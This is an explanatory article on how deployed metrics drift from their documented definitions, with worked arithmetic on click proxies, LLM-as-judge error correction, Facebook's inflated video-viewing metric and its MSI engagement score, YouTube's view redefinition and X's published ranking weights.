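# When deployed metrics drift from their documented definitions

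## How a metric's written definition and its code come apart

A metric is a number that an organization computes repeatedly to track something it cares about, such as user satisfaction or an AI model's ability to repair software. Each metric has a written definition and a program that computes it, and the two can differ. Most often, the definition includes something hard to measure, such as whether a recommendation was useful, and the program counts something easier to measure instead, such as whether the user clicked. The metric keeps its name, so people who see only the name and the number cannot tell that the substitution was made. Such gaps have appeared in social networks' figures, in research on recommender systems (programs that choose what to show a user), in the training of chat models and in the benchmarks that rank those models.

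A video service wants to know whether its recommendations satisfy its users. Satisfaction is the construct, which is what the metric is meant to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, so the service's analysts write down a narrower measure, the "welcome rate", defined as the share of recommended videos that the user was glad to get. This is the documented definition, the owner's written account of what the metric measures and how. It has two components, or parts that someone has to measure: which videos the service recommended, and which of them were welcome. The service's log lists every recommendation but doesn't record whether the user was glad to get it. Surveying users would take time and money, and the log already includes every click, so the engineer writes a query that divides clicks by recommendations. The query and the data it runs on are the implementation, and the result shown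 on the dashboard, 30%, is the reported number.

The click is a proxy, something easy to record that stands in for a component. Replacing a component with a proxy without renaming the metric is a substitution, and here it happened between the definition and the query. A click can be a poor proxy for value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out that a user may click an item only to learn more about it, reply to it in anger, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They built a statistical model of Twitter users in which a tweet's value to the user was an unobserved variable. To estimate this value, they assumed that nobody values a tweet on which they press "See less often". In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. This ordering fits common sense, though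 it depends on the assumption about that one button.

Some metrics hardly need a proxy. *Metric Semantic Layer* (Channe and Mirchandani, 2026) includes an entry for "rides_completed" from the central metric store at the ride-hailing company Lyft. The entry describes the metric as "Rides with drop off completed", and its code counts the rows of a table in which the field "is_dropped_off" is true. Lyft's systems record drop-offs anyway. The count is still only as reliable as that field, and Lyft makes a separate team responsible for the table.

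### Measurement theory

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for this problem, because most of what they study (intelligence, ideology, social class) is unobservable. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. In their account, a researcher infers an unobservable construct from observable properties using a measurement model, a set of assumptions linking the two. The simplest model of a person's socioeconomic status sets it equal to income. The result is too low for an artist with a fortune and a small income, even if the income data is accurate, because the assumption is wrong.

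Jacobs and Wallach's most consequential example comes from American health care, where models select patients for extra-care programs meant for those with the greatest needs. Many of these models measure need by cost. A patient with poor access to care costs less than an equally sick patient with good access, and so appears healthier. They cite an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to biased algorithms come from mismatches like this one, and that computer scientists overlook these mismatches because they tend to treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing.

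Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the construct it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, which has to be argued for with several kinds of evidence because no single test settles it. They distinguish it from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. A lack of reliability is easy to notice. For example, a model of teacher effectiveness gave one experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A click count can lack validity without showing this kind of inconsistency, since the same query on the same log returns the same number every time.

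Jacobs and Wallach caution that comparing a measure with others, which is one way to test its validity, can hide a weakness they share. COMPAS, a score that American courts use for a defendant's risk of reoffending, relies on arrest records, so it would probably agree well with other scores that have the same weakness. Similarly, a second metric built on clicks would agree with the welcome rate, but that agreement wouldn't show whether users were glad.

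Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a four-level scheme from political science in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI. The levels are the broad background concept, the systematized concept (an explicit definition), the measurement instruments, and the measurements. These correspond closely to construct, documented definition, implementation and reported number. The scheme separates the conceptual question of whether gladness is the right thing to ask about, which users can help discuss, from the operational question of whether clicks capture gladness. Systematic reviews of benchmark validity have to address both.

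### What a click count reads

The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are truly welcome. Users click welcome items at a rate *t* and all other items at a rate *f*. Welcome items then contribute *pt* to the click metric and the others contribute (1 − *p*)*f*, so the metric reads

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose the video service compares two recommender systems and shows 100 items from each.

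| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome items | 12 | 16 |
| Clicks on welcome items | 9 of 12 | 12 of 16 |
| Clicks on other items | 21 of 88 | 8 of 84 |
| Click metric | 30% | 20% |

System B is better by the written definition, 16% to 12%, but System A leads by ten points on the click metric. Users of both systems click three quarters of the welcome items, so *t* is the same. But *f* is about 24% for System A and under 10% for System B, possibly just because System A has more tempting thumbnails.

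Rearranged, the formula is *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both systems, and *t* is larger than *f*, the reading rises with *p* and the systems are ranked correctly. With System B's rates applied to both, System A would read about 17% and System B 20%. The levels would still be wrong, and System B's true lead of four points would appear as less than three, but the service would pick the right system. However, with everything else as in the table, the two readings are equal once System A's users click 12.5% of unwelcome items, only three points above the rate for System B.

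The same formula describes any yes-or-no measurement with errors. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves it for the true share, which gives the correction *p* = (reading − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). For System A, that is (0.30 − 0.239) / (0.75 − 0.239), or 12%. If *t* equals *f*, the divisor is zero and the reading gives no information about *p*.

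*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. In its example, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The raw score is then too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any model above that. Correcting the score requires estimating *t* and *f* from a sample that people have labeled by hand. In one of the paper's settings, about 200 labels were enough to bring the confidence interval under ten points. The video service would have to ask some users whether they were glad, which it had used clicks to avoid, but it would need answers only for a sample.

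The reversal in the table also happens with real systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models grade the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma's true score was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other, because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A different correction, which used hand labels for each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by roughly 14 points. So the correction doesn't fix a poor proxy, and comparing two systems requires *t* and *f* for each of them.

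### Four situations

The welcome rate went wrong in one particular way, and there are others that call for different repairs.

Sometimes the definition is precise and the code contradicts it. Wallach and colleagues encountered such a bug in their own industry work, where a metric was defined as the sum of several indicators but the code left one out. Facebook's error in average viewing time is another example. A case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch roughly fits too. The British benefits system Universal Credit needed each claimant's monthly income, but its code added up the wages that reached the claimant's account within a rolling one-month window. Someone earning £1,000 a month who was paid on March 30 and April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. In such cases, the owner can correct the code and recompute the number.

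When a definition is vague, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. For the welcome rate, "glad to get" could mean a dozen things, and the engineer had to choose one. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, whose definitions of a stereotype leave open whether a true generalization counts. The crowdworkers who took part in the measurement had to rely on their own understandings, which may have conflicted.

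Several programs can also compute metrics under the same name. Uber describes an operations team that computed "completed trips" from 18 months of stored data for a daily dashboard, while pricing engineers computed their own version from a different database for real-time services. Each version was valid for the team that made it. Problems arise when someone compares the two numbers or quotes one without knowing that the other exists.

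In the last situation, the metric's owner discloses the proxy, but readers still take it for the construct. The documentation of COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". A judge who reads the score as the risk of a new crime forgets that police sometimes arrest innocent people and that many crimes lead to no arrest. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds the same habit among AI researchers, who often report a result on a set of mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability. In such cases the code matches the definition but the definition does not match the construct, and the effect on people who rely on the number is much the same as when the code departs from the definition.

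### Drift and its neighbors

Operationalization drift is a gap between a metric's documented definition and its implementation. The term covers gaps that open over time, such as when somebody edits a filter without updating the description, and gaps that exist when the metric launches, as with the welcome rate.

"Drift" is not a standard term for this problem, and data engineers use "metric definition drift" in more than one sense. WhyDidItFail, a reference site on data problems, uses it to mean that a metric keeps its name while its meaning changes over time. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, applies it to teams that keep separate logic for the same metric. In *REGAL*, Agrawal (2026) uses "tool drift" to mean that the description of a software tool that an AI model sees no longer matches the computation the tool performs. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes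 how the language model behind a fixed identifier can shift when the provider changes how it delivers the model or replaces it.

Data drift is different because it can happen without any change to a metric's definition or code. Hex's *What is data drift?* defines it as a change in the statistical properties of the data a system receives, relative to the data its makers built it on. Chang, Halder and colleagues note in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* that language models often do worse when real text differs markedly from their training text. Data drift can also make an existing substitution worse. If a new style of thumbnail spreads and people begin to click more videos they don't want, *f* rises and the welcome rate rises with it, even though nobody has changed the query.

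Goodhart's law is the idea most easily confused with substitution. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) starts from the popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The law therefore applies only when somebody is trying to change the number. A substitution can cause errors without any such pressure, as when the welcome rate ranked the two systems wrongly before any engineer had tried to raise it.

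The two do meet once the pushing starts. *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both set out four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished, and the click metric is open to all of them:

- Regressional: clicks and gladness correlate imperfectly, so the most-clicked videos are partly just the most clickable.
- Extremal: the correlation holds for ordinary videos and may fail for the extreme ones that hard optimization turns up.
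- Causal: a bigger play button brings more clicks and makes nobody happier.
- Adversarial: video makers learn to write misleading titles.

How much damage this does depends on how the proxy errs. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish between a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, and a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, and that frequent large differences make harm more likely. Their proof concerns a measure being optimized, so it gives no estimate of the error in a number that people only read.

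An open redefinition is an announced change in what a metric's name stands for. At Lyft, the team responsible for a shared metric's meaning and the team responsible for its data must both approve any change, and the new version then goes out to every application that uses the metric. Channe and Mirchandani write that before this process, teams risked using different definitions, and some decisions relied on outdated ones. Announcing a change lets readers find out what the metric means, but it doesn't make the old and new numbers comparable. A chart that spans the change will mislead unless someone recomputes the earlier values.

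## Facebook's average viewing time and the missing short views

Until 2014, Facebook told advertisers little more than how many people had started watching a video. In May of that year, it launched a wider set of metrics, including "Average Duration of Video Viewed". Facebook defined this as everyone's combined watching time "divided by the total number of people who have played the video", as quoted in LLE One's *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2018), a filing in a lawsuit that advertisers later brought. But the code divided everyone's combined watching time, including that of people who left at once, by only the number of people who had watched for at least three seconds.

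With the new metrics, Facebook also changed what it meant by a "view". According to MarTech's *Facebook Upgrades Video Metrics To Track Duration Of Views & Audience Retention*, a view now had to last at least three seconds, and videos that started automatically as the user scrolled could count. A "play" was any start, however short. Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) points out that Facebook could fairly have divided the time from all plays by the number of plays, or the time from views by the number of views. Instead, the code divided the time from all plays by the number of views.

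Facebook's systems log both starts and playing time, so average viewing time didn't need a proxy as poor as the click in the welcome rate. But playing time is still only a proxy for watching. Techdirt's writer had let plenty of videos play while reading a post above or below them, and even a correctly computed average would count that time as viewing.

### The size of the error

Suppose *N* people play a video for *T* seconds in total, and a share *s* of them pass the three-second mark. By definition, the average is *T*/*N*, but the code calculated *T*/(*sN*), which is too high by a factor of 1/*s*. This factor depends only on the share of viewers who pass the three-second mark.

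Suppose 1,000 people play a video. Of these, 400 leave after one second on average and 600 stay for 20 seconds, for a total of 12,400 seconds. The definition divides this total by all 1,000 people, which gives an average of 12.4 seconds. The code divided it by only the 600 who stayed, which gave 20.7 seconds. Here *s* is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and the result is too high by two thirds.

Several news reports said that Facebook had counted only views of more than three seconds, which is slightly wrong. If the code had dropped the short views, the result in the example would have been exactly 20 seconds, the correct average for views of more than three seconds. In *Facebook and left censoring*, the statistician Roger Peng (2016) called the error "a classic case of left censoring", a term for data in which values below some limit are not fully recorded. He was working from one of those news reports,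 so he could not have known that the seconds from short views had stayed in the total. They account for the extra 0.7 seconds. This excess grows quickly as fewer people stay. If those who leave watch for one second on average, it is (1 − *s*)/*s* seconds, where *s* is the share who stay, or nine seconds when only a tenth of people stay.

Every person who scrolled past a video therefore raised its reported average. In the example, another 100 one-second plays would lower the true average from 12.4 to 11.4 seconds but raise the reported average from 20.7 to 20.8.

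Because *s* varies between videos, the error could also put them in the wrong order:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| People who played it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after one second | 400 | 800 |
| Stayed | 600, for 20 seconds | 200, for 50 seconds |
| Total watching time | 12,400 seconds | 10,800 seconds |
| Average by the definition | 12.4 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Average as computed | 20.7 seconds | 54.0 seconds |

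Video B holds its few remaining viewers for longer, but its average viewing time across all viewers is much shorter. An advertiser who trusted the definition would have wrongly picked it as the video people watched longer on average.

Facebook told Publicis Media, an agency that buys advertising for other companies, that it had probably overstated average viewing time by 60% to 80%. The formula converts this range into an estimate of how many people left early. If the overstatement is 60%, 1/*s* is 1.6, so *s* is 62.5%. At 80%, *s* is 55.6%. If the range describes typical videos, roughly 38% to 44% of the people who played one left within three seconds. The range alone isn't enough to work out actual viewing time, because the same overstatement is possible for a video that people watch for five seconds on average and one that they watch for fifty.

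The error also affected "Average Percentage of Video Viewed", because Facebook computed it from the average duration. The faulty formula could give impossible results. If 90% of people leave a ten-second ad after one second and the rest watch to the end, it gives an average of 19 seconds. Kristen Sussman, the founder of the agency Social Distillery, noticed a figure implying that everyone who saw an ad had watched all of it. "I don't think it's mathematically possible," she told Marketplace (2016). An automatic check for averages close to or above the length of the video would have flagged cases like hers.

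### Disclosure and correction

Facebook disclosed the error in August 2016 in its help center for advertisers. Millman's *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos* quotes the post, which described how Facebook had "defined" the metric and how it had "calculated" it. Few people outside advertising noticed until September 22, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported the error, along with the 60–80% range from a letter Publicis had sent its clients.

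The next day, David Fischer, a Facebook vice president, published a statement saying that Facebook had found the error "about a month ago" and fixed it immediately. He apologized and said the error had not affected billing or Facebook's other video metrics.

The claim about billing is plausible. Digiday's *Facebook's video metrics screw-up, explained* reports that advertising agencies said they bought video ads based on other measures, such as impressions, ten-second views and completed views. One of them, GroupM, had been checking its campaigns with an outside measurement company, Moat, and already knew that people watched only briefly. However, a metric that doesn't affect prices can still influence how much an advertiser buys. Techdirt describes average duration as a leading metric for publishers judging which of their videos engaged people, at a time when many were putting resources into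 video.

Facebook replaced the faulty metric with "Average Watch Time", which includes plays of any length. *Why Facebook's Ad Buyers Are Not Happy Right Now* (Toh, 2016) quotes a company statement saying that Facebook changed the name "to make it clearer what we measure". Publicis told clients that Facebook was "coming up with new names for what they were meant to measure", and called for outside companies to verify the numbers.

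Giving the corrected metric a new name kept charts from showing a sudden fall in viewing that never happened. But it also made the size of the correction harder to see, since nobody would notice a drop without comparing the two series. An advertiser who knew a video's plays and three-second views could correct an old average by multiplying it by the number of three-second views and dividing by the number of plays.

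### What the advertisers alleged

Advertisers sued Facebook in October 2016, at first based on what the company had admitted. Two years later, after obtaining internal documents, they also accused it of fraud. By then the plaintiffs were LLE One, a social media marketing agency, and an advertiser named Jonathan Murdough.

The advertisers alleged that the real overstatement was 150% to 900%. They cited two cases from an internal Facebook summary, in which the error had raised the average viewing time from 2.0 seconds to 17.5 and from 2.4 seconds to 17.3. If the three-second rule was the only fault, about 89% and 86% of people had left these videos before three seconds. The two ranges don't necessarily conflict, since they may cover different sets of videos, and people probably scroll past ads more often than past other videos. LLE One's later filing, *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval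 and to Direct Notice of Settlement* (2019), describes inflation by "several orders of magnitude", but the advertisers' highest figure, 900%, is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

The advertisers' other main allegation was that Facebook had known about the error for much longer than a month. They quoted a July 2015 message in which an engineer described the mismatch between the total time and the count of views. They alleged that a manager wrote in June 2016 that there had been "no progress on the task for a year", and that Facebook then kept reporting the wrong numbers for several more months while it prepared a "no PR" plan to replace the metrics quietly and "obfuscate the fact that we screwed up the math". If this is true, Facebook introduced the new name at least partly to hide the error.

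A Facebook spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that suggestions the company had tried to hide the problem were false, and that it had told customers about the error on discovering it. Facebook's lawyers argued that the complaint mischaracterized the company's documents, according to the advertisers' own filing, LLE One's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Sealing Portions of Fourth Amended Complaint* (2018).

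No court decided who was right. In April 2019 the judge allowed the fraud claim to go ahead on procedural grounds. According to Gibbs Law Group's *Facebook Fails to Nix Advertisers' Fraud Claims* (2019), an account by one of the advertisers' law firms, Facebook had waived its main argument by not raising it in earlier motions. The two sides settled that summer, two days before the advertisers were due to ask the court to certify their class. Facebook agreed to pay $40 million but continued to deny liability in LLE One and Facebook's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2019). The advertisers' lawyers thought the sum was up to 40% of what they could realistically have won at trial.

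The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on June 26, 2020, for a class of more than a million advertisers. The court listed several questions common to the class, including whether Facebook fixed the error promptly, but did not decide them. The settlement also does not measure the harm. It divided the money according to how much each advertiser had spent on video ads, even though some of them, as Facebook had pointed out, had probably never looked at the faulty metrics.

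### When the error began, and why

Early reports and the advertisers' complaint dated the error from the metric's launch in May 2014, which would mean it lasted more than two years. By 2019, the advertisers had examined Facebook's records and source code and moved the start date to February 2015. The LLE One motion gives the duration as about 18 months.

The later date changes the likely cause. If the metric had been wrong from the start, the obvious explanation would be that the new meaning of "view" caused a mix-up, and whoever wrote the code could have divided by views when the definition called for plays. But if the error began in February 2015, the code presumably used the right count for its first nine months and a later change broke it, which would make this a case of drift in the ordinary sense.

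The advertisers also alleged that in January 2015 Facebook found a different error, which had inflated the same two metrics by 40%, and that it introduced the correction slowly so that advertisers wouldn't notice. That correction may have created the new error a few weeks later, but this is a guess based on two dates. Courthouse News reported that Facebook's lawyers spoke of a "software error", which is consistent with almost any explanation. The case ended without a public finding on who changed the calculation or why.

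### YouTube's new definition of a view

YouTube also changed which short views it counts, but it did so by openly redefining the metric. Since March 31, 2025, it has counted a view each time one of its short videos (Shorts) starts to play or replay, with no minimum watching time. It kept the previous count as "engaged views". On August 24, 2026, it extended the new rule to long videos, podcasts and live streams. In a post published five days earlier, YouTube (2026) gave the example of a user who holds the cursor over a thumbnail until the video starts to play. The first frame now counts as a view. If the user lets the video run for some seconds, that also counts as an engaged view, as does clicking on a video to watch it.

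The arithmetic is the same as in the Facebook case. If 1,000 people start a video and 600 of them become engaged viewers, the old rule gives 600 views and the new one gives 1,000. The count is multiplied by 1/*s*, a 67% increase, with no change in the audience. Unlike Facebook, YouTube announced the change and kept the old count where it mattered most. Creators' pay still depends on engaged views, as do most of the statistics YouTube gives them, including average view duration. YouTube also said that its recommendations would not change.

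The main benefit of the new rule is easier comparison between platforms. TikTok and Instagram already counted views of their short videos this way, and marketers told Digiday that a common rule would help them compare creators across the three services. But the rule makes views harder to compare over time. Creators can still follow engaged views, which continue the old series. YouTube shows that number only to a video's creator, a restriction that Privacy Forum's *Want inflated YouTube view counts?* criticizes, so the old series ends for outside researchers. The new rule also applies only "going forward", so the public total for an older video combines views counted under both rules.

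With two counts, readers can repeat Facebook's mistake in reverse. Suppose the 600 engaged viewers in the example watch for 20 seconds on average, or 12,000 seconds in total. Multiplying that average by the public view count gives 20,000 seconds, again too high by a factor of 1/*s*. Every number YouTube published would be correct, and the announcement explains the difference, but readers who haven't seen it could still make this error.

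The announcement also leaves one of the two definitions vague. A view now has an exact rule, but an engaged view, the measure that determines creators' pay, requires a click or "watching past the initial seconds", and YouTube doesn't specify how many seconds that is. Weinstein (2026), in *The truth about the change in YouTube view counts*, notes that the company never made its earlier counting method public.

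Publishing a metric's definition also doesn't prevent faults in the data. In August 2025, Jeff Geerling, who makes videos about technology, and many other creators saw the view counts of their new videos fall sharply. Geerling reported in *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* that his likes and revenue had held steady, which made a real loss of viewers unlikely. YouTube had not announced any change to what counted as a view, and the cause was apparently outside the company. Filter lists used by ad-blocking software had begun to block a web address through which YouTube recorded views. Geerling reported in *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (2025) that desktop views recovered in September, at about the time the lists stopped blocking the address.

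## Facebook's score for meaningful social interactions

Facebook could correct its average viewing time because its written definition specified the numerator and denominator. A later metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, was defined less precisely. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the company's product managers. Until then they had tried to show each user relevant content, and he now wanted them to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but wrote that "the time you do spend on Facebook will be more valuable".

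Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of internal company documents, describe how Facebook turned this purpose into a number. Each interaction that a post prompted was worth a certain number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction (an emoji such as "love" or "angry"), reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
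| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook arranged the News Feed, its personalized list of posts, to encourage as much of this interaction as possible.

The "social" and "interactions" parts of the metric were fairly easy to measure. Facebook's systems already record interactions, and the multipliers for closeness are a plausible way to tell social contact from other activity. "Meaningful" was harder to measure because it could refer to affection, usefulness, or how much a conversation mattered to the people in it. Facebook's staff used effort and emotion as a proxy. They regarded comments and emoji reactions as more meaningful than likes, partly because choosing an emoji takes an extra step (Nieman Lab, 2021).

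The announced definition was too vague for any code to contradict it, so the drift was not a coding error. The points became the working definition. Effort is a reasonable first guess at what makes an interaction meaningful, since people write at length to those they care about, but they also do so when they are angry, and a hostile comment could receive as many points as a kind one.

Facebook had a business reason to count comments, too. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A score that rewarded comments suited the goal of keeping users, whether or not the comments were friendly.

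### How a quarrel outscores a family post

Suppose a family announcement receives mostly likes, while a post about a divisive topic starts an argument:

| | Family post | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, at 1 point | 200, for 200 points | 40, for 40 points |
| Reactions, at 5 points | 10, for 50 points | 60 angry ones, for 300 points |
| Significant comments, at 30 points | 2 long ones, for 60 points | 30 hostile ones, for 900 points |
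| Total | 310 points | 1,240 points |

The quarrel scores four times as high as the family post, although it has only 130 interactions to the family post's 212. If friends wrote everything under the family post and strangers wrote everything in the quarrel, the multipliers could reverse this result, but the one for friends would have to be more than four times the one for strangers. The multipliers would not reverse the result if the quarrel were among friends.

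Giving angry reactions no points would lower the quarrel's score to 940, still three times the family post's. Comments are the larger problem, because even with angry reactions at zero, the family post would score higher only if a comment were worth less than 7.5 points. A click count is a poor measure when people click on things they don't want. This score adds to that problem by giving the most points to an action that anger readily provokes.

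### What Facebook's staff found

The change brought some of the benefits Facebook hoped for. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one internal memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than content from distant acquaintances. The part of the score that rewarded closeness therefore seems to have served the announced purpose.

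But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. The surveys matter because they measured users' opinions directly instead of inferring them from behavior. They don't show which part of the change users disliked. The new ranking also reduced the reach of many professional publishers, and some users may have been unhappy only about seeing fewer of those publishers' posts.

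Facebook's data scientists blamed the weight given to reshares and comments. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," researchers wrote in internal memos. In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned 480,000 points before any multiplier. BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

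Political parties also adapted. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own behavior, so their accounts are not proof, but they match what the data scientists found in the content itself. Constella Intelligence, an outside firm, measured a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism. This evidence is weaker because the clashes could explain much of the increase without any change in ranking.

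Once publishers and political parties learned which posts did well, the score influenced the behavior it was meant to measure. The score had been a weak proxy for meaningful interaction from the start, and people now had a reason to exploit that weakness, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

### Changes to anger and reshares

At least one employee had already asked whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the News Feed with more controversial than agreeable content. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's account of a *Washington Post* investigation. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, but their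 level of activity didn't change, so counting anger had apparently not helped the business.

Corrections applied after scoring could be less effective when a post's score was very high. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put such a post at the top of a feed.

The algorithm's treatment of reshares was harder to change. One component, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. The viewer at the end of a long chain may have no connection to the person who wrote the post, so downstream MSI had little to do with friends and family. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of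 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook would therefore be using MSI to judge a fix for MSI. A change that removed hostile comments would lower the score, and that drop would look the same as one caused by a loss of friendly conversation. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

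Facebook also revised the metric itself. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists internal notes about keeping bullying, "engagement-bait" and excessive comments out of the count, about whether sticker comments deserved less weight, and about a round of changes for the first half of 2020. MSI figures from 2018 and 2020 may therefore not be comparable, even though the metric kept its name.

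Facebook's representatives didn't dispute that the score had side effects. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any algorithm risks promoting content that some users find objectionable or harmful, and that Facebook had a team working to reduce the damage. Spokesperson Dani Lever told the *Post* that the company was working to limit content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. That is true, but the staff memos made the narrower claim that the change had worsened political and news content on Facebook.

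### X's published ranking code

The public learned of Facebook's points because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to the authorities. X, then still called Twitter, published much of its own ranking code on March 31, 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains its core in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each tweet that a user might see, machine-learning models predict the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, retweet it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

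score = *w*₁ *P*(like) + *w*₂ *P*(reply) + *w*₃ *P*(retweet) + …

Tweets with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Some weights are negative, so a tweet loses points if the user is likely to mark it as uninteresting. Twitter published the weights separately from the code because it adjusted them often. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, on the weights. By his reading, relative to a retweet, a like had half the weight, a reply had 27 times the weight, and a reply that the tweet's author answered had 75 times the weight. Allen thought the formula was very similar to MSI.

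X's 2023 code relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, according to helloai's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*. On January 20, 2026, X released a new version in which a single model, adapted from the language model Grok-1, uses a user's past behavior to predict 15 actions, including likes, replies, blocks, mutes and reports. PPC Land (2026) found that the release left out the numerical weights, the trained model and the data needed to train one. A reader could see that the score included replies, but not whether they counted for more than likes. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and worried that it gave only a pretense of transparency.

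X added the working weights on August 13, 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. By then the model made about sixty predictions for each post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* analyzes the August code and lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for reporting the post.

The weights apply to one user's predicted probabilities, whereas Facebook's points counted interactions that had already happened. Many people missed this difference, divided 234 by 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post and a 0.2% chance that they will reply. Leaving out the other predictions, the score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.002, or 0.06. A more provocative post, with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.16 and ranks higher. If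 there is also a 0.05% chance that the user will report the second post, its score falls by 0.117 to 0.043, below the first post's.

According to comments in X's code, the weights also compensate for how rare an action is, so a weight of 5 doesn't mean that X considers a reply ten times as valuable as a like. If users are ten times as likely to like a typical post as to reply to it, the two terms contribute equally to the score. Outsiders therefore need both the weights and the model's predictions for real users and posts to work out what the feed favors. The program also adjusts the sum in several ways. For example, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of further posts by the same author.

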